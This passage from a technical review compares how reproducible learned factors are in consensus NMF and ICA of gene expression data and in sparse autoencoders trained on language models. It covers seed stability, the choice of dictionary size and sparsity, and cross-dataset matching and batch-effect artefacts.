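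At a false discovery rate of 5%, consensus NMF found 61% of the genes in the activity program. The same procedure with ICA found 57%. Clustering found 56% even with the true cell labels, which a biologist wouldn't have, because a cluster can't separate an activity program from the cell types that run it. Consensus NMF was better at finding the cells than the genes. With a usage cutoff of 10%, it correctly classified 91% of the cells that ran the program and 94% of those that did not. Among the cells that ran it, the correlation between true and estimated usage was 0.74.

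These are good results, but the simulation was favourable to NMF. It generated each cell's expected expression as a weighted sum of programs, which is the form NMF assumes. Its programs could also raise a gene's expression but never lower it, which suits NMF because NMF can't represent repression. The benchmark shows that consensus NMF can recover programs when its main assumptions hold. Even then, when cell types had realistic proportions, consensus NMF missed some rare ones unless the simulation also made their programs more distinct.

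### How much do SAE features depend on the seed?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

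Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Training more SAEs helped only slowly, and with nine, about 35% of features still appeared in just one. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Feature absorption gets worse with longer training, so they doubt that it is the main cause of the low overlap. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations and not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

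They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which could mislead anyone who compares them. Earlier research had matched features between SAEs from neighbouring layers in this collection, and the shared seed may explain part of that agreement.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They pair the directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$ of two dictionaries one to one and average the cosines, ignoring their signs:

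$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the $n$ features. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. They would get this score if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, or if 60% of the pairs were identical and the other 40% had a cosine of 0.5, so it is not the share of features that came back. Song and colleagues also used a different setup, with half as many features, a different part of the network and only the decoder's directions, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The two results are therefore compatible.

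How well features matched their partners also depended strongly on how often they were active. The rarest features, active on at most about two tokens in a million, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

Song and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, using artificial data with known features. When the SAE had as many features as the data, the two scores rose together during training, and a TopK SAE ended with an accuracy of 0.97. The standard L1 version reached 0.63, which is close to chance. The data had 16 directions in eight dimensions, and two random sets of that size would score roughly 0.6.

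In another experiment, the SAE had 160 features and the data had only 80. Accuracy was 0.95, but consistency between runs was 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that a spare feature can settle on any of several good matches for a true one. The scoring also lowers consistency, because the 80 spare features count in the comparison between runs but not in the comparison with the truth. Spare features can therefore make consistency low even when the rest of the dictionary is correct.

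An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even when its features have not settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference with 5 million activations and closer still with 25 million. But in one TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference SAE at 5 million, and 29% at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of the smaller and larger runs converge as the data grow, but the proof requires the features to be identifiable. Without that assumption, more data need not make two runs agree.

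### Which features fail to return?

The most detailed study of the problem is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. They chose one SAE as a reference. For each feature in the reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Two features could share a match, but requiring one-to-one pairs gave almost the same result.

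On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable share fell at first with more training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

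The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling, such as a particular string of letters at the start of a word, while stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are less active. Removing the unstable features made the reconstruction only slightly worse and had little effect on GPT-2's predictions when it ran on the reconstructed activations. Removing the stable features did much more damage, even though far fewer were removed.

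This asymmetry is partly to be expected. Training minimizes reconstruction error, and missing a direction that explains a lot of variance would raise that error substantially in any run. The test also averages over ordinary text, and a feature with a small average effect could still matter a lot in the few places where it is active.

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features of different runs have anything in common. The individual features do not match, but they occupy much the same part of activation space. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for the first SAE's own. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features in one SAE also worked about as well on the others. SAEs trained from different seeds therefore seem to cover a shared region with different sets of directions,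 which is the rotation problem confined to part of the space. But that region's effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable features, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't narrow down the feature's direction much.

In a simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, some real features often failed to reappear when the fit was repeated. The simulation had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The learned versions of the 80 general features came back in nearly every run and matched the true ones, while those of the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

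These 20 features violate Hillar and Sommer's spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. When two or more of these features are active together, many other pairs in the plane produce the same sum. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 features by using only examples in which a single unstable feature was active. Such examples play the same role as pure samples in NMF. The simulation shows that a shared low-dimensional region is enough to cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

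The type of SAE also matters. The table below gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for four types with similar numbers of active features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
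|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, the more stable an SAE is, the less accurately it reconstructs the activations. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 SAEs than with TopK. But Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were among the most consistent of seven types, and that L1 SAEs were less consistent. Many features in their L1 SAEs were hardly ever active, which lowered the average consistency. The training settings may therefore matter as much as the type of SAE, and the ranking of types is unsettled.

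### Remedies for unstable SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary from several unstable ones. They pooled the features of several SAEs and went through them in order, dropping any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one they had already kept. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features from this pool that had reappeared most often, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better on two of four standard tests of SAE quality and slightly worse on the other two.

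This is essentially consensus NMF for SAEs, since it pools the factors from many runs, removes those that rarely recur, merges duplicates and refits. Unlike consensus NMF, which represents each cluster by its median, Gerasimov and colleagues keep whichever copy they come to first. They also let the new SAE's directions change during the refit, while consensus NMF holds the metagenes fixed and refits the usages. Some directions became less stable during this extra training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

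Unlike consensus NMF, an ensemble of SAEs need not involve any consensus. The simplest version, which Gadgil, Lin and Lee proposed in 2025, trains several SAEs from different starts and joins all their features into one large dictionary, whether one SAE found them or all did. This may improve the reconstruction, but it skips the filtering step that makes consensus NMF informative. Another proposal, mutual feature regularization, trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar features. Agreement between those SAEs is then weak evidence that the features are right, because the training objective favors it.

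In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs for vision models. These SAEs restrict each feature's direction by tying it to archetypes, which are representative points derived from the training data. This adds an assumption instead of comparing runs, much as assuming that pure samples exist makes the NMF solution unique. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

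*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) also changes the training objective, adding a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs. In SAEs trained with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Most of this rise in the percentage came from a smaller total, because the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. At one sparsity level, about 1,700 of 16,384 survived. If 35% of those were shared, that makes about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number roughly doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable dictionary size. The obvious test would be to compare it with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 features, which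 they did not do.

### Stable factors can still be wrong

Repeating a fit from different starting points tests whether the optimizer reaches the same solution each time. It cannot test what all the runs share, such as the data, the number of factors and the model's assumptions. PCA gives the same answer every time, yet in Kotliar and colleagues' simulation its components were mixtures of the true programs, because those programs did not meet PCA's assumptions.

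Consensus NMF removes the variation between runs, but not errors that occur in every run. In the same simulation, the most stable number of factors was not the true number. With four factors, Brunet and colleagues' leukemia samples fell into four groups that were stable from run to run, but nobody knew what the fourth group meant biologically. Kotliar and colleagues applied their method to 10,939 pancreatic cells from four donors, and for many cell types it returned several programs that differed by donor. Those differences are in the data, so they will reappear in each new run.

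In SAEs, feature absorption is a clear example of an error that can recur across seeds. The merged dictionary has a lower training loss than the true one, so better optimization makes every seed more likely to produce the same wrong dictionary, and pooling features across seeds would keep the error. A strong bias can make runs agree whether or not it is correct. The L1 penalty is biased toward merged dictionaries, and L1 SAEs were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison.

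When two solutions fit equally well, a consensus favours the one the algorithm reaches more often. The self-organizing map separated the two main forms of leukemia in about 70% of its runs, and that separation happened to be correct. But the 70% depends on the algorithm and its starting values, and is not the probability that the answer is right.

A factor that fails to return can still be real, as were the 20 features in the plane and the rare cell types that consensus NMF missed. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given the feature's description could predict where it was active with 87% accuracy, but the feature it was paired with in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A filter that keeps only stable features would discard this one.

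Stability is still a useful screen. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. But finding errors that come from a method's assumptions requires changing those assumptions. Finding a program with both NMF and ICA is a harder test than finding it 200 times with NMF, although the two methods can still share a mistake because both assume that contributions are additive.

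## How many factors are there?

Agreement between runs means little if every run used the wrong number of factors. Researchers have to choose that number before running NMF or ICA, just as they have to choose a dictionary size before training an SAE. The quality of the fit can't show which number is right, because adding a factor never makes the best possible reconstruction worse. With one factor per sample, NMF can reproduce an expression matrix exactly by making every sample its own metagene.

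In ICA, unlike in PCA, changing the number of factors can change every factor. ICA usually starts by using PCA to compress the data to that number of dimensions, then rotates the axes within the compressed space, so a different number produces a different space. The factors in NMF and SAEs also depend on one another, because each helps fit what the others leave unexplained.

With too few factors, programs that often occur together can merge into a single factor. With too many, one program can split across several factors, and other factors may fit noise.

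### Stability as a guide to the number

Kairov and colleagues looked for a number between these extremes in their cancer datasets, which contain 13,027 samples. They ran ICA with 2 to 100 factors, repeated each fit 100 times and scored the stability of every factor. For each number of factors, they sorted the scores from highest to lowest to get a stability profile. The scores decline evenly when there are few factors, but when there are many, a large group of them has low scores, between 0.2 and 0.4. They plotted all the profiles of a dataset together and fitted two lines, one to the even decline and one to the mass of unstable factors. They prefer the number of factors at which the two lines cross.

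This number was 29 for METABRIC, the largest of the breast cancer datasets. It ranged from about 15 to 30 in the larger datasets and depended only weakly on the number of samples.

However, the crossing point shows where the algorithm starts to give inconsistent answers, which need not be where the biology runs out. Kairov and colleagues also followed individual factors in METABRIC by matching them to metagenes from an earlier study of other datasets:

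| Signal | What happened as the number of factors grew to 100 |
|---|---|
| Cell division | Once found, one factor continued to match it clearly |
| Myofibroblasts (cells that help form scar tissue) | Found above 7, but less stable above 45 |
| Inflammation | Found robustly only above 38 |
| Immune cells | Found from 4, with several matching factors from 30 |

No single number of factors suits all four signals. The preferred number, 29, is therefore too small to find inflammation reliably, and it is just below the point where the immune factor starts to split into more specific factors that Kairov and colleagues attribute to T cells, B cells and myeloid cells.

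Choosing too many factors did less harm than choosing too few. Across the datasets, 90% of the factors found at the preferred number still had a counterpart when ICA computed 100 factors, and about 15% had split. The main drawback was that more factors were dominated by one gene or a handful. In METABRIC, 98 genes dominated such factors, and these genes overlapped strongly with those that are more active in breast tumours with estrogen receptors. Some of these factors therefore have a biological meaning, although a single gene doesn't really count as a program.

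Researchers who study bacteria often use a later rule, OptICA, which McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021) tested on four datasets in *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*. According to the review *The iModulon framework*, OptICA aims for the largest number of factors that still gives few single-gene factors. For each candidate number, it counts the factors that involve more than one gene and the factors that match one from the largest fit, then picks the number at which the two counts are equal. *Pan-Genome Analysis of Transcriptional Regulation in Six Salmonella enterica Serovar Typhimurium Strains* uses a correlation above 0.7 as the criterion for a match. When the candidate number is small, the second count is lower because many factors are still fused and have no match. When it is large, nearly all factors have a match, but the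 first count is lower because many involve a single gene.

In *Reconstructing the transcriptional regulatory network of probiotic L. reuteri*, this happened at 60 factors, but only 35 were consistent enough across runs to keep. The number a user sets can therefore be far from the number kept. The answer also depends on the largest number tried, because that fit serves as the reference. McConn and colleagues could at least compare their choices with known regulons, the sets of genes that one regulator controls, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

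### Different signals at different sizes

In *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities* (2020), Way, Zietz and colleagues asked whether researchers should choose a single number of factors at all. They compared PCA, ICA, NMF and two kinds of autoencoder, which are neural networks that compress each sample into fewer numbers and rebuild it from them. They fitted each method to real and scrambled versions of three datasets, at 28 sizes from 2 to 200 factors, with five random starts for each combination, for a total of 4,200 models.

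Subtle signals needed more factors than strong ones. A classifier could recognize most types of cancer from models with few factors, but it needed models with more factors to predict whether a tumour had a mutation in a particular cancer gene. In normal tissue, the factor that best separated men from women came from an NMF model with 200 factors, and only three genes, all on the Y chromosome, had much weight in it.

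The best number of factors also depended on the algorithm. PCA found signatures of two kinds of white blood cell, neutrophils and monocytes, with six factors, and adding more factors never improved them. The clearest neutrophil factor came from an autoencoder with 14 factors, and the clearest monocyte factor came from NMF with 200. Way and colleagues concluded that no single number of factors or algorithm is best. They also noted that the usual statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors often conflict, and recommended combining factors from many models.

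This comparison favours large models, because it takes the best factor at each size, and a model with 200 factors has far more chances to match a given signal than a model with five. Many known gene sets still matched most strongly at small or intermediate sizes, which is good evidence that more factors can make some signals harder to see. A drawback of combining all the models is that it left Way and colleagues with 30,850 factors to interpret for each dataset.

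### What do larger SAEs add?

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found an SAE feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting, and it resembles the division of the immune factor into three cell types. But larger SAEs also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones, such as features for individual chemical elements.

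*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines both effects in eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, so it did not indicate a natural size.

Their first method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so Leask and colleagues swap the overlapping features instead. They found that features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error.

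Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smallest SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the error of the SAE that had the feature was 13% higher. Small SAEs therefore miss some things entirely, as well as representing others coarsely.

Some features in larger SAEs resembled several smaller ones at once, which suggests that features had merged as the dictionary grew. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each of three colours and three shapes has six features, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine, and uses only one. The sparsity rule favours the nine-feature dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape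 separately.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the large SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

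Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find a complete list of indivisible features at any one size, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. They have strong evidence that small SAEs are incomplete, but weaker evidence that large ones contain mixtures, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Approximately decomposing a direction also doesn't prove that the network builds it from those parts, since the network could have a real Einstein feature whose direction happens to overlap with those for science and German.

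### Narrow dictionaries and the wrong sparsity

A small SAE doesn't simply leave out the concepts it has no room for. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that it mixes them into the features it does have. Suppose that concept A occurs at 100 token positions and concept B at 20 of those. Their directions are perpendicular, each has strength one, and the SAE has a single feature. If the feature points exactly along A, it misses B at 20 positions, for a total squared error of 20. If it contains $t$ parts of B to one part of A, the lowest possible error is

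$$\frac{80t^2+20(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}$$

This is smallest, at about 15.3, when $t$ is about 0.24. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with these proportions, and its feature did contain about a quarter as much of B as of A. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the tilt, because the tilt doesn't make the feature active more often. If two concepts occur together less often than chance, the feature for one contains a negative amount of the other.

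Hedging in language models has been measured by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and comparing it with a copy trained for just as long without the additions. Old features that contained pieces of missing concepts should lose those pieces to the new features. In one case, a new feature for style sheets in web pages took over part of an older feature for links to files of any kind. Hedging in Gemma-2-2B was by far the worst in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above chance with 65,536.

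Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to avoid absorption by requiring the first few hundred features to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first few thousand, and so on. This keeps general concepts in the early features, but each early group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it suffers from hedging. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several tests by giving the early groups less weight, although neither problem disappeared.

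Researchers training SAEs must also choose how many features should be active at each token, a number with no direct counterpart in standard NMF or ICA. They usually treat this choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the number has a correct value. They generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active features learned all 50 correctly. With 18 active, it still learned many of them, but with five active, every feature it learned was a mixture of the known ones.

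Reconstruction error would not have revealed the mistake. With five features active, the SAE with the wrong features had a lower error (2.73) than a dictionary of the correct ones (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when too few features are active, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training that starts from it will move away from it.

For real models, where the right number of active features is unknown, they suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between the SAE's feature directions. Mixed features share components, which should raise this average. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct value of 11. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active, and simple classifiers built on the SAE features also worked best at about 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active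 features. Leask and colleagues' SAEs had 35 to 44, so some of the mixtures they found may have come from excessive sparsity rather than dictionary size.

The measure assumes the true directions are nearly perpendicular, as they were by design in the artificial data. If a network represents dogs and cats with similar directions, the setting with the lowest average may not be the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low. In one SAE with 750 active features, they suspect the setting was too high for some features and too low for others. If so, no single setting would be right for the whole dictionary.

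### Lost features can return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case for a true list of features. Like Hillar and Sommer, they assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed dictionary, here called atoms, and that all combinations occur. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. With any smaller dictionary, an exact description of every input must use at least $2K$ active features for some inputs. If the assumptions hold, the number of atoms is a property of the network.

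They also prove that an SAE too small to hold every atom will still recover the most common ones, provided its sparsity is right. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers is proportional only to the square root of the dictionary size. But it leads to the testable prediction that many features of a small SAE should survive in all larger ones.

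Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes, with a cosine of at least 0.7. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

Their theory also allows for nested concepts, and predicts that a general feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary has room for both the general feature and the specific ones. They followed a feature for words that start with "a". The table gives the share of words with three particular beginnings on which it was active:

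| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature nearly disappeared and then came back. But the larger SAEs also had more active features per text, up to 128 compared with 32 in the small ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip no longer occurred. They conclude that excessive sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

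The example also shows why matching directions isn't enough. In the SAE with 2,048 features, the "a" feature still had almost the same direction as in the largest SAE, but it was off for most of the words it should have covered. Embedding models are also a limited test, because Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their predictions on the layer-by-layer activations that most SAE research uses.

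### A true number or a choice of scale?

There may be a true number of factors that is hard to find. Alternatively, cells and neural networks may have structure at several resolutions, in which case the number depends on the resolution we choose. These ideas are partly compatible, because a complete list could have a definite length and still include both general factors, such as "music", and specific ones, such as "jazz". The disagreement is over whether general factors belong on the list or only summarize specific ones.

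Splitting alone isn't enough to decide this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes artificial data with no such levels, on which a random dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. Dorrell's result on nested concepts supports the same conclusion. A useful control would be to train the same SAEs on artificial data made from a flat list of features, with realistic frequencies and correlations, and check whether real activations produce more splitting than the artificial data does.

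Another possible test is to count the features in use as the dictionary grows, since the count should eventually level off if the list is finite. In *ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, the count rose from 1,497 to 9,228 as the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536. It increased by 40% to 50% with each doubling, with no sign of levelling off. But a very long list with many rare features would give the same curve. So could a single continuous quantity, such as colour, if the SAE covered its range with ever more features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) leaves open whether SAEs do this in practice.

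Following a general feature through larger dictionaries, while keeping the sparsity suitable, is more informative. If the feature is only a summary, specific features should permanently replace it, but if it is a unit, it should persist or return, as the "a" feature did. The next question is whether the network uses it. If later layers respond to music in general, adding the "music" direction should have a similar effect on texts about jazz and texts about opera.

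This test works less well for gene expression. An immune metagene that was the sum of metagenes for T cells, B cells and myeloid cells would add nothing to the fit of NMF, so it could disappear from a large model even if biologists found it useful. New data would help more. For example, if the three cell types always entered tumours in the same proportions, adding patients whose treatment had removed only their B cells would reveal a separate B cell factor. McConn and colleagues identify the diversity of the samples and the chosen number of factors as major influences on the factors that ICA finds.

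The evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on the factor. Cell division remained a single factor as the number of factors rose to 100, and a signal such as the presence of a Y chromosome has no finer levels to split into. Immune cells, however, divide into types such as T cells, which have subtypes of their own. For factors like these, the number depends on the scale a biologist chooses, and reporting only one fit doesn't show what other scales would have produced.

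## Do the factors reappear in new data, and which are artefacts?

A factor can return in every run and at every dictionary size and still reflect a quirk of its dataset. Testing whether it is reproducible in Kairov and colleagues' sense requires independent data. Many laboratories have measured the same kinds of tumour, so cancer researchers can factorize each dataset separately and look for matching metagenes.

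### Matching metagenes across datasets

*Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes* (Cantini, Kairov and colleagues, 2019) matched metagenes by reciprocal best hits, a rule biologists also use to find corresponding genes in different species. Two metagenes from separate datasets match if each has its highest correlation with the other. Suppose an immune metagene in one dataset has its highest correlation, 0.5, with an inflammation metagene in a second. If the inflammation metagene has a correlation of 0.8 with another metagene in the first dataset, the immune metagene has no match.

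Cantini and colleagues applied this rule to 14 colorectal, 8 breast and 4 ovarian cancer datasets. They compared PCA and NMF with several versions of ICA, including stabilized ICA, which repeats the fit and favours components that recur. In colorectal cancer, stabilized ICA left 65 of roughly 970 metagenes without a match in any other dataset, while NMF left 129 and PCA left 173. The average metagene from stabilized ICA had a match in about six of the 13 other datasets, compared with about four for the other methods.

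These counts prove little by themselves, because the rule sets no minimum correlation. Imagine two datasets with $k$ metagenes each, all made of random numbers. A given pair is a reciprocal best hit if its correlation is the largest of the $2k-1$ in its row and column of the correlation table, and the probability of this is $1/(2k-1)$. With $k$ possible partners, a random metagene has a match about half the time, or in six or seven datasets out of 13. Real metagenes differ from one another too much for this to be a fair baseline, but it shows that the rule can produce many matches from random numbers alone.

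Matches are more convincing when they agree with one another. If metagenes A, B and C represent the same program, and A matches B and B matches C, then A should also match C. With 70 random metagenes per dataset, A would match C less than 1% of the time. The matches from stabilized ICA formed much tighter groups than those from NMF or PCA. In PCA, only the first few components formed a dense group.

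Cantini and colleagues subtracted each gene's average expression before running PCA or ICA, but they couldn't do this for NMF because it doesn't allow negative numbers. The NMF metagenes were therefore strongly biased towards average expression. Some genes are very active in almost every tumour, so two such metagenes can correlate across datasets even if they share no program. Cantini and colleagues removed this effect by regressing each metagene on average expression and comparing only the residuals.

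The comparison somewhat favours ICA, because NMF was not stabilized in the same way. But ICA produced tighter groups than NMF even without stabilization, so repeating the fit doesn't fully explain the difference.

The version of ICA that made the usages independent, instead of the gene weights, did much worse than the others and produced far fewer tight groups. This is a reason for caution about SAEs, which also place their main requirement on the usages. But the result may not carry over, because these datasets have far more genes than samples, while SAE training data has far more samples than dimensions.

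The four ovarian datasets contain the same 418 tumours measured with four technologies, so ideally every metagene would match. Stabilized ICA again did best, but 36 of its metagenes had no match, and the average correlation between matching metagenes was only 0.40. A change of technology can therefore alter a metagene considerably, even when the tumours are the same.

### Checking matches against known regulators

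Biologists already know many regulons in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they can check whether the factors that reappear are also correct. In *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets*, Sastry, Hu and colleagues (2021) ran ICA separately on five *E. coli* datasets from 2004 to 2019. Two came from sequencing and three from microarrays, and the experiments ranged from nutritional supplements to bacteria that had evolved resistance to antibiotics. They counted two factors as matching only if each was the other's best match and their correlation was at least 0.3.

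Of the 336 factors, 151 had a match in at least one other dataset, and 110 of those corresponded to a known regulon. Five groups of matching factors included a factor from every dataset, and nine more included factors from three or four datasets. This is strong evidence that ICA can recover real regulation from very different experiments.

More than half of the factors had no match, but many of these were probably not artefacts. Some reflected genetic changes in a particular strain, such as a deleted gene. Only one factor of this kind had a match, presumably because the other datasets contained different strains. Other unmatched factors belonged to regulators that are active only under special conditions.

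Noise is a more likely explanation for the factors that nobody could interpret. They made up 30% to 50% of the factors from microarrays, compared with 9% and 21% in the two sequencing datasets. Their usages also varied more between repeated measurements of the same condition. Checking repeated measurements has no direct counterpart for SAEs, because a language model computes essentially the same activations every time it processes the same text.

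A factor can also fail to match because one dataset is too small to separate it from others. All five datasets had a factor for CysB, which regulates the use of sulfur, and these factors shared 87% of their genes on average. But in the smallest dataset, with 56 samples, the CysB factor also included many genes for making other amino acids. A weighted sum of ten factors from a 278-sample dataset accounted for about half of the variation in this factor's gene weights. Reciprocal best hits compare factors one at a time, so they miss such mixtures. One-to-one matching of SAE features has the same weakness when a feature in one dictionary corresponds to several in another.

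### Artefacts that reproduce

A batch effect is a difference between groups of samples that comes from how or when a laboratory processed them. In 2010, Jeffrey Leek and colleagues found such effects in nine large public datasets. According to *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation*, up to 99.5% of the measured features in these datasets correlated with at least one technical variable.

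*Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a study that found more than 4,000 genes expressed differently between people of European and Asian descent. Akey and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the laboratory had produced most of the European measurements two years before the Asian ones, so the date could explain the differences as well as ancestry could. A factorization of this dataset might well return a factor that separates the two groups, but repeating it from different random starts would not show whether ancestry or date was the cause.

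A second laboratory that measured both groups at the same time would expose this artefact, but new data can't expose one whose cause is the same everywhere. In Cantini and colleagues' colorectal datasets, one group of matching metagenes correlated with GC content, the proportion of the letters G and C in a gene's sequence. GC content affects how efficiently common technologies measure a gene, and it is nearly the same for a given gene in every patient. The resulting factor can therefore reappear in new data as reliably as a real program does. A biologist has to compare the metagene with the genes' physical properties to recognize the artefact.

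Statistical corrections for batch effects work poorly when the biological groups are unevenly distributed over the batches, as *A novel batch effect correction framework for robust integration of high-variance data* explains. In the case above, subtracting the difference between the years would also remove any real difference between the populations. Correction isn't always necessary, either. In simulations described in *Using genome-wide expression compendia to study microorganisms*, correction helped when there were a few sources of technical variation. With many sources, the original structure was detectable without correction, and correcting the data could remove some of the biological signal. Combining data from many laboratories may therefore be safer than correcting data from two.

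### The mix of samples decides which factors appear

An earlier analysis of 5,372 human samples suggested that gene expression has surprisingly few dimensions. Its first three principal components separated blood cells, malignant cells and nervous tissue from everything else, and the fourth tracked measurement quality. Lenz, Müller and colleagues repeated the analysis on another 7,100 samples in *Principal components analysis and the reported low intrinsic dimensionality of gene expression* (2016). The first three components were similar, but the fourth now separated liver samples from the rest.

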